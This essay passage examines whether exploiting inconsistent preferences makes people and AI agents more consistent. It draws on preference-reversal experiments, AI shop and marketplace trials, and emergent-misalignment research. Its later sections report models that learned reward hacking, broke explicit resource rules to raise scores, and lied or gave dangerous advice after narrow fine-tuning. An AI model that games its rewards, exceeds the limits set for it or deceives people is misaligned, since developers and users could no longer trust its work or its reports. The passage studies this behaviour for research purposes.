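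A commenter on the essay pointed out that the consistent replicators must first get established. Suppose a consistent agent takes one unit of time for each step of a task, while a sloppy one takes 0.99 units but has a 1% chance of error at each step. The sloppy agent finishes first whenever it makes no errors. Its chance of completing n steps without an error is 0.99^n, which is above one half for up to 68 steps, so it usually wins on tasks that short. The commenter granted that the calculation no longer holds once a consistent agent exists that can exploit the sloppy one.

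Software may also be easier to exploit than people. Bales mentions in a footnote that an adversary might obtain an AI system's source code, which would make some kinds of exploitation more likely. With a working copy, a trader could ask the agent, first in a simulated office and then in a simulated home, what it would pay for an hour of computing. The trader could repeat this for thousands of goods, restarting the copy each time so that it never became suspicious. If many firms used the same model, a series of trades that was profitable against one copy might work on all of them. The trader would still need a way to offer the goods in both contexts, but would no longer have to guess the agent's rates.

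The agent's owner can run the same tests, but would have to find every flaw, while the trader needs only one. The owner also has the easier defence mentioned earlier, a record of past trades, which would stop the trader without changing the agent's preferences. The record wouldn't stop someone with a copy of the agent from using it to find an argument or a false story that makes the agent hand over the money directly. If copying makes money pumps easier to find, it makes these other methods easier to find too, so Bales's point about substitutes still applies.

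### The search for a pumped person

People have traded with each other for thousands of years, so if cyclic preferences were easy to exploit, we might expect to find victims. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the research literature for such victims. They found 107 articles that combined "money pump" or "Dutch book" with words for transitivity or its absence, checked the titles and abstracts, and read in full any that showed signs of an empirical test. None demonstrated that a person had been continually exploited because of cyclic choices among three or more options.

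They also searched for work on preference reversals, in which people choose one option over another while putting a higher price on the one they didn't choose. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether anyone lost money as a result. In those four, the experimenters used arbitrage to take money from participants, most of whom soon reduced their reversals or the amount they lost from them.

The lack of reported victims is only weak evidence that money pumps are rare or short-lived among people. The second search shows that researchers have seldom tried to produce one, and a dealer who had found a customer to exploit this way would have no reason to publish. The search also looked only for *continual* exploitation, so it would miss someone who lost once and then stopped. And if Laibson and Yariv are right, ordinary markets would produce few victims even among people with very inconsistent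 preferences, so the lack of victims doesn't show that people's preferences are consistent.

Victims may also be hard to recognise, since the traveller might like going round in circles. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, an online discussion, gives the example of badly addicted gamblers, who are said to want the trance of playing and to find a jackpot an unpleasant interruption. It also offers a useful test, which is whether the person looks for cheaper ways to get the same intangible pleasure. A traveller who enjoyed the circuit should look for one that cost less than $150.

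Arkes and colleagues think researchers have cared too much about consistency and too little about accuracy. Their example is the belief that there is a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does. These credences are coherent, so no bookmaker could make a Dutch book against someone who holds them. The South African government delayed treatment because of a similar belief, and by one estimate the delay led to about 330,000 deaths. Someone who gave a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it doesn't would be open to a Dutch book but would make far better medical decisions.

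### AI agents in business

Since 2025, researchers have let AI agents buy and sell among parties who might take advantage of them. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which some agents act for customers and others for competing businesses. The best models came close to the best possible results for customers when searching was easy, but did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first proposal it received. *Magentic Marketplace* reports that this made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous to a business as offering quality.

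The tendency to take the first offer is the nearest thing in these experiments to an inconsistency across contexts. Suppose two restaurants charge the same and one is better. An agent that takes whichever offer arrives first will pick the better restaurant on some days and the worse one on others, although its customer doesn't care who replied first. On the bad days its choice is dominated by an offer it could have had by waiting. The restaurant that gains from this only has to answer quickly to sell one meal to one customer, so it doesn't need a money pump. The agent may not prefer the first offer, since it might have stopped looking before it compared the two.

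*Magentic Marketplace* also tested the agents' resistance to manipulation. Being easy to manipulate is a separate weakness from having inconsistent preferences. A business that tricks a customer's agent with a false claim about its food exploits the agent's credulity, and the trick could work even if the agent ranked every meal consistently.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius lost money in the first phase. Employees goaded it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic reports that customers also talked it into discounts, and that it gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who made up 99% of its customers, Claudius praised the question.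 It later announced a plan to eliminate discount codes but was offering discounts again within days.

On the shop's books, the cubes resemble the computing hour, since Claudius sold them for less than they had cost. It might have valued a cube more when ordering stock than when talking to a customer. But it might equally have believed customers' reasons for deserving a low price, or failed to check what the cube had cost. Anthropic's account, in which employees goaded Claudius, best fits the explanation that customers persuaded it.

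The return of the discounts is better evidence of preferences that varied with the context. Claudius favoured ending discounts when discussing the shop's finances, but favoured granting them when talking to customers. All these conversations drew on the same money, so its choices in one undid its choices in another. But customers only had to ask for a lower price, without discovering a cycle in its preferences or arranging a series of trades. A shopkeeper with consistent preferences who was too eager to please would have lost money in the same way.

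The shop ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its first phase, a model that is now several generations old. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in the second phase, though people could still manipulate it. The shop could therefore succeed while remaining exploitable, much as Bales says of boards and democracies.

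None of these losses shows that an AI agent has been money-pumped in the strict sense. To show that, an experimenter would have to offer Claudius a series of swaps at stated prices, with no flattery, pleading or false claims, and find that the shop ended up with the stock it started with but less money.

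## Whether being exploited in one setting changes choices in others

Since the 1980s, economists have run experiments in which people lose money by trading bets in this way. Some economists also checked whether people who had lost money became more consistent in settings where nobody could exploit them.

### One pair of bets, two rankings

The bets come in pairs, such as this one:

- The P bet (P for probability) gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
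- The $ bet gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

On average the P bet pays $3.86 and the $ bet $3.85. Many people say they would rather play the P bet, but put a higher price on the $ bet when they consider each one separately. In this preference reversal, choosing and pricing are the two contexts.

The psychologists Slovic and Lichtenstein first reported the pattern in 1971, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. In *Preference Reversal*, Braga (2003) reports that when people stated selling prices for imaginary bets, 42.5% of responses combined a choice of the P bet with a higher price for the $ bet, and only 3.1% showed the opposite reversal. With real payoffs, the figures were 32.1% and 4.8%. The imbalance matters because carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions, though Braga warns that random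 errors needn't split evenly.

Slovic and Lichtenstein's explanation was that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and then adjusting too little for the odds. The P bet almost always pays, so it needs little adjustment. The $ bet needs a lot, so people overprice it.

Experimenters usually give people a reason to state honest prices. The participant names the lowest price they would accept for a bet, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the participant sells at the offer. Otherwise they play the bet. Someone who values a bet at $3 does best by saying $3, because a higher price could make them miss an offer above $3 and a lower one could make them sell for less than $3. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott used this method in 1979, hoping to discredit the psychologists' result, but still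 found many reversals.

The economist Glenn Harrison later calculated that inconsistent answers in one such experiment had cost people only about 0.64 cents per decision. Braga thinks the true cost was higher, because Harrison could count only the part that shows up in people's answers. Braga also suspects participants didn't notice any cost.

### Turning a reversal into a loss

Arbitrage makes the loss from inconsistent preferences obvious. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview in which Lichtenstein tried it on a student, using the same two bets with points in place of money. The student had chosen the P bet over the $ bet all three times, but had priced the P bet at 400 points each time and the $ bet at 500, 650 and 550. Lichtenstein proposed that he buy the $ bet from her for 550 points, swap it for the P bet, and sell her the P bet for 401. He agreed to each step, ended up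 with no bet and 149 fewer points, and asked how many times they were going to go through this.

Of the four arbitrage experiments that Arkes and colleagues found, *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) showed the weakest effect. Arbitrage cut the average cost of a reversal by 39% but didn't make reversals, which were already uncommon, any rarer. The trader's profit on a reversal is the difference between the two prices, so participants had probably moved their prices closer together without making the order of those prices match their choices.

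Later experiments had much larger effects. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, forced participants whose answers conflicted through a losing cycle of trades. In a group limited to two of these transactions, reversals fell from 39 to 5. In a group with no limit, they fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. In *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003), the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds of arbitrage, and was below 5% after the ninth. In *Rationality Crossovers* (Cherry and Shogren, 2007), only 2 of 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds.

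Unsurprisingly, people stop giving an answer that loses them money every time. These results show that people can remove an inconsistency once a trader has exposed it, but an agent with compartmentalized preferences may have thousands of others that no trader has found. Whether the agent removes those too depends on whether it applies what it learned from one loss to its choices in other settings.

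### New bets and grizzly bears

Chu and Chu offered a new set of bets to people who had lost money on an earlier set, and the participants avoided exposing themselves to arbitrage in the new set too. They may only have been wary of the same trader, so this is a modest kind of transfer.

Cherry and colleagues also included hypothetical tasks in which nobody could trade, and lotteries whose prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Reversals declined in these tasks as well. A reversal there could not cost anyone money, so a person reacting only to the threat of loss would have had no reason to change their answers. This is the most direct evidence that exploitation in one context can make a person's preferences more consistent in another where exploitation is impossible.

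People may not need to lose money to change their choices. In one version of Cherry and Shogren's experiment, participants learned about money pumps from hypothetical examples and lost nothing, yet the effects were similar. If an explanation is enough, an agent that understands the argument can correct itself before it meets a trader. But participants who have just heard why a pattern of answers is foolish may also avoid it to please the experimenter, which is easiest when the questions are hypothetical because no money is at stake.

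Cherry and Shogren also found that people who had been through arbitrage, real or hypothetical, later stated lower prices for other lotteries with a small chance of winning, even when these were not paired with a P bet.

Economists who estimate the value of parks or wildlife have a practical interest in such results because they often rely on surveys about things that nobody sells. McIntosh (2014), in *Preference reversals*, proposed building arbitrage into the survey questions.

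### A lower price or a changed preference

Cherry and colleagues report that people stopped reversing mainly by lowering the price they stated for the $ bet. Someone who chooses the P bet, but prices it at $3 and the $ bet at $5, can become consistent either by cutting the $5 to $2.90 or by choosing the $ bet instead. It is hard to tell from a lower price whether the person now wants the bet less.

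The pump did not change the preferences of the student in the interview. He saw that he could escape it by pricing the $ bet at 399, but said he would do this "just to make myself look rational", because he wouldn't really sell the bet for so little. He also said that he wouldn't be any happier playing the $ bet than the P bet. Pricing the $ bet at 399 would have protected him from Lichtenstein, but anyone who becomes consistent in this way risks a loss elsewhere. If a random buyer had offered the student 450, he would have had to sell a bet that he would rather have kept.

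For other people, the original price may have been the mistake. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that people often price a $ bet above its average payout, although most people avoid risk in direct choices. Suppose a bet pays £3.42 on average. Someone who prices it at £4 but would rather have a sure £3.50 has overpriced it, judged by their own choices. If arbitrage leads them to lower their price to £3.40, their pricing has improved, but they still prefer the sure £3.50 to the bet.

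Many people may also have no exact price in mind. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) found that people take longer over choices that turn out to be part of a reversal, and they explain their results by a combination of imprecise preferences and overpricing. If any price from 350 to 650 points seems about right to someone, arbitrage gives them a reason to name one near the bottom of that range, without any change in what they want. The student's prices for the $ bet did vary by 150 points, while his price for the P bet never changed. But even his lowest price for the $ bet, 500, was too high to make him consistent.

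People lowered their prices even for lotteries that were not paired with a choice, which suggests that they did more than adjust prices to match their choices. They may have learned what long shots are worth to them, or only a rule of thumb that one should price long shots low. An experimenter could test which by offering each person a real choice between the bet and a sum slightly above its new price. Someone who had come to value the bet less would take the money, while someone following a rule to avoid being exploited might keep the bet.

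### Markets in which nobody is pumped

Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about everyday life from the arbitrage experiments. They argue that people outside a laboratory rarely meet such an open money pump except in confidence tricks. People protect themselves from those tricks with simple habits that don't require consistent preferences, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door. In ordinary markets, buyers and sellers see prices and make good or bad deals, but no trader puts them through a cycle of trades.

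This experience might still correct mistakes, through what Loomes and colleagues call market discipline. Suppose five people bid for a bet, and the two highest bidders buy it at the third-highest bid. One of them values the bet at £3 but bids £5. If the price is £4, she pays £1 more than the bet is worth to her and should bid less next time. If the price is £2.50, she gets a bargain, and if it is £6, she buys nothing, so neither result gives her a reason to change her bid. The market-discipline hypothesis holds that people tend to correct only the errors that have left them worse off. With enough repetition, the market price should then reflect the true valuation of the person whose bid sets it, while other people's bids can stay wrong indefinitely.

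People who are unsure what a bet is worth may move their prices toward the market prices they have seen. This can look like learning, even though those prices contain no information about how much they would enjoy the bet. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, found that after five repetitions of an auction, people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and reversals in the usual direction were no longer more common than the opposite kind. The auction price came from the low end of what sellers asked, so moving toward it would lower most people's prices. It would probably lower the price of the $ bet most, because people's ideas of a reasonable price vary more for a bet with a large prize. Reversals could therefore have disappeared without anyone discovering a mistake. Loomes and colleagues note that sellers in that experiment tended to follow earlier prices.

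To limit this problem, the experimenters set the price at the middle bid or asking price, so that drift would pull high and low prices toward the middle without lowering them overall. They divided 175 students into groups of five or seven. The $ bet gave a 19% chance of £18 and the P bet an 81% chance of £4. Each student took part in buying and selling auctions for both bets, with six rounds of each, and then chose once between the bets. The table compares the first and last rounds.

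| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between selling and buying price, $ bet | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average gap between selling and buying price, P bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Chose P, higher selling price for $ | 49 people | 42 people |
| Chose $, higher selling price for P | 10 people | 19 people |
| Chose P, higher buying price for $ | 39 people | 41 people |
| Chose $, higher buying price for P | 10 people | 12 people |

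The gaps between selling and buying prices shrank, as the hypothesis predicts, and in the market prices they became too small to distinguish from zero. But reversals persisted, with the total going from 59 to 61 with selling prices and from 49 to 53 with buying prices. Among students whose selling prices for both bets were close to the market price in the last round, 29% made the usual reversal, compared with 24% of all students, even though market discipline should work best on people with such prices.

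Loomes and colleagues suggest that people learned how the auctions worked, and so stopped asking too much and bidding too little in the hope of a better deal. But if people work out what a bet is worth only when asked for a price, nothing in an auction shows them that their price conflicts with a choice they would make elsewhere. An arbitrageur shows them the conflict by combining the prices and the choice in a single series of trades, which the auctions never did.

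A trader could therefore still have made money from the students. In the last round, the average student would have paid £3.61 for the $ bet and sold the P bet for £3.15. A student with those prices who preferred the P bet would have lost 46p each time a trader sold them the $ bet, swapped it for the P bet and bought the P bet back.

Market experience can even replace one inconsistency with another. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) reports two experiments with repeated auctions. Bids moved little toward observed prices, but people showed a strong tendency to bid less after a bad result. A moderate amount of experience eliminated the usual reversals. With more, people began to make the opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet while putting a higher price on the P bet. They seem to have been lowering their prices in reaction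 to losses, so the prices agreed with their choices only temporarily as they fell.

The arbitrage experiments also lowered the prices people stated for the $ bet, so a fall in the usual reversals does not by itself show that people have become consistent. To show that, a study has to count reversals in both directions. Arbitrage does give people a reason to stop lowering the price once it agrees with their choices, because a trader who looks for both kinds of reversal can exploit the opposite kind too.

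Some studies have tested milder forms of experience. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let people watch lotteries being played before they chose and set prices. This reduced the usual reversals, but they remained more common than the opposite kind. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that when people actually played the bets, even for no money, their answers were consistent with stable preferences plus random errors, while answers about purely hypothetical bets were not. Seeing results apparently helps people answer more consistently, but it does not teach them to compare one context with another as arbitrage does.

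### Seven months later, with different goods

The evidence for transfer from arbitrage comes from only three experiments, and Cherry and Shogren worked on two of them. No one seems to have directly replicated any of the three. The tasks to which the lesson spread were also very similar to those in which people had learned it. Even the grizzly bear was a prize in a lottery that people had to choose and price in the same experiment. An agent might learn to distrust its prices for long-shot bets but still value an hour of its time differently at work and at home.

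List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, looked for transfer between settings that were less alike. They studied children aged 6 to 18 at an American shopping mall that hosted sports card shows. Each child made 11 choices between combinations of juice boxes and bags of crisps, and received what they had picked in one of them. List and Millimet checked these choices for cycles. For example, a child might choose 2 juices and 4 bags of crisps when 5 juices and 2 bags were available, but elsewhere choose the 5 juices and 2 bags over 3 juices and 4 bags. If the child always likes having more, they must prefer 3 juices and 4 bags to 2 juices and 4 bags, so no single ranking fits both choices.

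The 58 participants who had come for the card show averaged 1.74 violations, while the 219 others averaged about 4.5. Perhaps consistent children are just more likely to collect cards. To find out whether trading made a difference, List and Millimet gave some of the others, selected by the hour they visited the mall, about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia to keep, sell or swap. Seven months later, the participants who returned made similar choices between packs of gum and chocolate bars.

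Violations fell by an average of 1.93 among people who had received cards and traded them, and rose by 0.09 among those who had received no cards and stayed out of the market. Most of the drop came from the 19 who had become regular traders. Their violations fell by an average of 3.58, compared with 0.43 for the 21 who traded only the cards they had been given.

If this is an effect of trading, it carried over to different goods and a different kind of decision, and lasted for months. But only 104 of the original 277 participants came back, and those who became regular traders chose to do so. The fairest comparison is therefore between people who received cards and people who didn't, regardless of what they did with them. In the second round, those who had received cards averaged 2.95 violations, and those who hadn't averaged 3.45. The two groups had been almost identical at the start, so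 the gift appears to have prevented about half a violation per person. List and Millimet's estimates that used the gift in this way were too imprecise to rule out no effect. In the published version, which draws on more than 800 participants, they also conclude that market experience makes choices more consistent.

Even if trading did make the children more consistent, exploitation may not have been the reason. List and Millimet suggest that people learn in the card market, which includes many arbitrageurs, that acting on instinct is expensive. But the children could also have improved by imitating other traders or through practice at comparing bundles of goods. Nobody recorded whether the children who improved most had lost anything to a dealer.

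## Whether training makes a model's preferences agree across contexts

Yudkowsky expects training to remove the inconsistencies in an AI model's behaviour that lead to losses. *Agency and Coherence* quotes his example of an agent that pays five apples for something on Monday, swaps it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then swaps the oranges for four apples, which leaves it one apple short. If training penalizes the loss, it adjusts whichever parts of the agent made those trades until they no longer undo each other's trades.

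Yudkowsky compares making an agent consistent through training to doing arithmetic. A person can reach a true statement about numbers by following the rules at each step of a long calculation, even though no part of their mind has checked each step against all numbers. Training could likewise make an agent's preferences consistent by correcting many small parts of the agent, even if no part ever compared all of those preferences.

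Arbital points out that a programmer who sees an agent waste money going round in circles will want to stop it, even if they aren't looking for inconsistency and whatever they think of decision theory. But Arbital allows that a very capable agent could keep one form of inconsistency if some kind of training were strong enough to produce the agent and yet sure to overlook that inconsistency. The agent would also have to tolerate the inconsistency, since otherwise it might alter itself to remove it. Arbital makes a second exception for inconsistencies that do no damage, because removing them isn't worth even a little computing power.

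Training may also fail to make an agent's preferences agree across contexts for other reasons. No training process covers every situation, so an agent that acts consistently in situations like those it was trained on may not do so elsewhere. Training on a wide enough range of situations might instead produce an agent that explicitly maximizes expected utility and keeps doing so in new ones, though it may be very hard to predict what it would want there. Developers might also accept some inconsistency to save computing power, though they have less reason to as computing gets cheaper. Or they might want an inconsistent agent. One proposal for handling moral uncertainty has an AI give each decision to a randomly chosen part of itself, with each part representing a different moral theory. Such an agent might still become consistent, because one part could use its turn to rebuild the whole agent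 in its own favour, or the parts could agree to merge.

Preferences that disagree between contexts plausibly fall under Arbital's first exception, because training often scores a model on one task at a time.

### Two tasks, two scores

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score. Training then changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One attempt, from the start to the score, is called an episode.

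Suppose a company trains a model to repair software and to analyse data, in separate episodes. In both tasks the model has some credits and some hours of computing, and it can buy or sell hours. Different teams wrote the two scoring rules. The repair team counts each unused hour as worth 3 credits, and the analysis team counts it as worth 5, although the company values all unused hours equally. The training process tries to maximize

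*J* = average repair score + average analysis score.

The first term depends only on what the model does in repair tasks and the second only on what it does in analysis tasks, so nothing in *J* compares the two. The model does best by valuing an hour at 3 in repair tasks and 5 in analysis tasks, so training produces two exchange rates and keeps them different. A model that used a rate of 4 in both would sometimes give up 3.50 for an hour that added only 3 to its repair score.

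Suppose the company joins the tasks into one episode. The model repairs some software and then analyses some data, with one stock of hours and one balance of credits for both tasks. The score at the end counts each unused hour as 4. During the repair, someone offers to buy an hour for 3.10 credits, and during the analysis, someone offers to sell an hour for 4.90 credits. The table shows how the trades change each score.

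| | Separate repair score | Separate analysis score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 3 and 5, accepts both offers | +0.10 | +0.10 | −1.80 |
| Rate of 4 throughout, refuses both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the joint episode penalizes the same trades that separate training rewarded, but it may not make the rates equal. If the model only meets these two offers, rates of 3.20 and 4.80 are as good as a single rate of 4, because the model still refuses both offers. Training would have to include offers between those prices to remove the remaining gap of 1.60.

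The company could also have produced agreement without a joint episode by having both teams count an hour as 4. The model would then learn the same rate from each team, without anyone needing to exploit it.

*Agency and Coherence* observes that developers mostly train each model by itself, not among agents that try to exploit it. The paper argues that this puts less pressure on the model to be consistent, although enough of this weaker pressure may add up. The separate episodes, however, create no such pressure, because a model can earn the highest possible score with two rates.

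*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves a similar result about beliefs. A language model first learns by predicting text, and training scores each prediction in its own context. Suppose two writers each produce half of the text, one always asserting a certain claim and the other always denying it, and the style of a passage partly reveals who wrote it. If the writer who asserts the claim wrote 70% of the passages in one style and 30% of those in the other, a perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in the first style and 0.3 in the second. A trader can sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, charging 70 cents in the first style, and then buy it back for 30 cents in the second. The trader gains 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More text or a larger model wouldn't prevent this, because these predictions are already as accurate as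 possible.

Style is evidence about the author, and Dragonevskiy agrees that a model predicts well when it uses that evidence. But Dragonevskiy argues that the model's users choose the style of their questions for their own reasons, and their choice is not evidence of whether the claim is true. The theorem therefore describes a mismatch between predicting text and giving answers. It applies to a model that only predicts, whereas developers train chatbots further, and that training could supply the missing comparison.

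### What longer tasks change

Developers now also train models on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps using tools such as a code editor or an outside service. A long task links contexts as a long plan does, so a preference that leads the model to waste money in one part of the task will tend to lower its final score.

The penalty may be hard to detect. Suppose that luck moves the final score of a long task by about 50 credits in either direction. It would then take more than 1,500 episodes with the two bad trades, and as many without them, just to reduce the typical error in the comparison to 1.80 credits, the amount the trades lose. Training should therefore remove large losses well before small ones. It may also remove losses without changing the model's rates. For example, the model could learn to check, before selling an hour, whether it will need that hour later.

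Even if episodes are longer, training doesn't compare what the model does in one episode with what it does in the next if each starts with a new budget. Training also doesn't push preferences to agree if they never affect a score, such as preferring one writing style in emails and another in reports.

Training removes only the losses that lower the model's score. Shen (2026) shows this in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* with a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. Shen built tasks with explicit rules, such as a limit on how often the model could call an outside service. The model could always complete the task within the rules, but could score higher by breaking them. When these tasks made up 25% of the training, the model learned to break the rules in 97.9% of attempts at one task, each time scoring higher than any permitted strategy could have.

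Shen also varied whether the model had permission to use the extra resources, while keeping the score the same. Training on the score alone therefore did not reward the model for treating the two situations differently. After training, it did more real work in both, and its violations rose sharply where it lacked permission. Agreement between contexts was the problem here, because the developer wanted the model to use the service freely with permission and sparingly without it.

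In another version, Shen subtracted a fixed penalty if the model broke a rule at any point in the episode. A model trained with this penalty on resource tasks then tried 32 new tasks that required it to keep evidence up to date as the requirements changed. It completed 89.1% of them without a violation, compared with 53.1% for a model trained on the score alone. The improvement carried over because the same model did both kinds of task. They shared no budget, and no trader had exploited the difference between them.

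### One set of parameters

A model uses largely the same parameters in every context, so training that changes its behaviour in one will often change it in others. Suppose a model's rate for an hour of computing is the sum of a general value, initially 3, and an adjustment for each setting, initially 0. Training then raises the rate at work to 5 by increasing the general value and the work adjustment by 1 each. The rate at home therefore rises from 3 to 4, although training didn't target it.

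Both rates were 3 before the training and are now 4 and 5, so the change spread across contexts, but the contexts no longer agree. If the training had also included examples at home with the old rate of 3, the model could have fitted both sets of examples by learning a different adjustment for each context, and the home rate would have stayed at 3.

Large models do show this kind of spread. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Betley and others published in 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on a narrow set of examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, unasked and without warning. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment,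 where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want.

In one of the experiment's two controls, the assistant wrote secure code, and in the other it wrote the same flawed code for users who requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control made the model misbehave widely in the original tests. Since the second control used the same code as the main experiment, the code alone can't explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model had learned from what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

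Others have found the effect with different training material. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Before the fine-tuning, the researchers had identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with honesty. Strengthening that pattern in the fine-tuned model raised its honesty score to between 74% and 80% and roughly halved its misaligned answers. The fine-tuning apparently changed the model's behavior without changing its internal representation of honesty.

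*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the behaviour spreads through shared parameters. Zhang and colleagues compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The activity had shifted in similar ways for the training prompts and the test questions, and the shifts were more alike where the two kinds of prompt shared more internal activity. The activity before fine-tuning also helped predict how badly a model would later answer particular questions.

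In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the spread in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 models whose parameters are public. (This is Ariel Goldstein, not the philosopher Simon Goldstein.) It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a bad character already latent in the model, some stress the intentions that the examples imply, and others point to the training process itself. Measured misalignment also depends heavily on who or what judges the answers, and some of it may be a general loss of ability.

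None of these models lost anything when it behaved well in contexts outside its narrow task. Training still made the models' behaviour in one context more like their behaviour in another, without any trader, shared budget or losing loop. Agreement across contexts is therefore weak evidence that a threat of loss produced it.

### Good behaviour in chat

The agreement was also partial in the original experiment. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the researchers reworded the prompts to resemble coding tasks. Dubiński and colleagues studied what happens when developers try to remove the misalignment by adding good examples. They asked models questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", first alone and then with a cue from the training material. For models trained on code, the cue could be an instruction to write the answer inside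 Python code.

| Training | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
| Helpful conversations mixed with 20% insecure code (GPT-4o) | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations (GPT-4o) | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users had asked for (GPT-4.1) | near 0% | 7.1% |

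In the second experiment, the models looked safe on ordinary questions even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. A cue brought out broad misbehaviour, so a model trained on insecure code would give harmful advice on other subjects if the request looked like code. The last row shows that the teaching control also misbehaved when the question resembled its training, which revises the earlier finding about that model. The effect hardly appeared when the researchers repeated that test with GPT-4o.

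Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that good examples mostly correct the general ones. The same thing happens to the model with a general value and two adjustments when its training includes examples from home. Trained on the mixture, the model can do well on all its examples while behaving differently in each setting, and nothing in the training penalizes the difference.

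A study Anthropic published in November 2025 found such a split in a much more realistic training process. Its models learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and then misbehaved more widely. The researchers then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Dubiński and colleagues report that the misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests but persisted in agentic tasks, with up to 70% of the original misalignment remaining on some of them.

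The 70% is the highest figure, not an average, but it fits well with training on separate episodes. The safety training scored the models' behaviour in chat, and that behaviour improved. Training didn't penalise a model for the inconsistency if it was honest in conversation and cheated on a coding task. The developer has a reason to object, because it wants honesty in both settings, but the inconsistency alone doesn't make the model exploitable.

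Developers sometimes tie bad behaviour to a context on purpose. In inoculation prompting, they add a statement to the training prompts that permits the behaviour, such as "you may cheat on this task", hoping that the model won't then cheat elsewhere. Anthropic found that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, however, the statement became a cue for misaligned behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under such a statement. When they later repeated the statement, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. Anthropic used reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own attempts, and this may be one reason the method worked better there.

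### Asking the same thing another way

These experiments deliberately gave models bad habits, but researchers can also test ordinary models for disagreement by asking them for the same judgement in different ways. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) did this with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. They described a person's tastes and asked each model how much that person would pay for certain flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

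There were two kinds of question about a person's preferences. The first asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. The second gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change before the person was indifferent between them. The answers should be consistent with each other. Suppose a model's answers to the first kind of question are $400 for one flight and $460 for another, and the flights cost $300 and $330. The person would gain $100 from the first flight and $130 from the second, so the second could cost $30 more before the person was indifferent. If the model's answer to the second kind of question is $50, no single set of values fits all its answers.

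Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, always in a new conversation, and averaged the answers so that random variation would mostly cancel out. They then looked for the set of values that best fit all of a model's answers. The error columns show the typical remaining error as a share of the listed prices. The other two columns cover 48 pairs of offers.

| Model | Error, flights | Error, hotels | The two methods disagree | They favour opposite offers |
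|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

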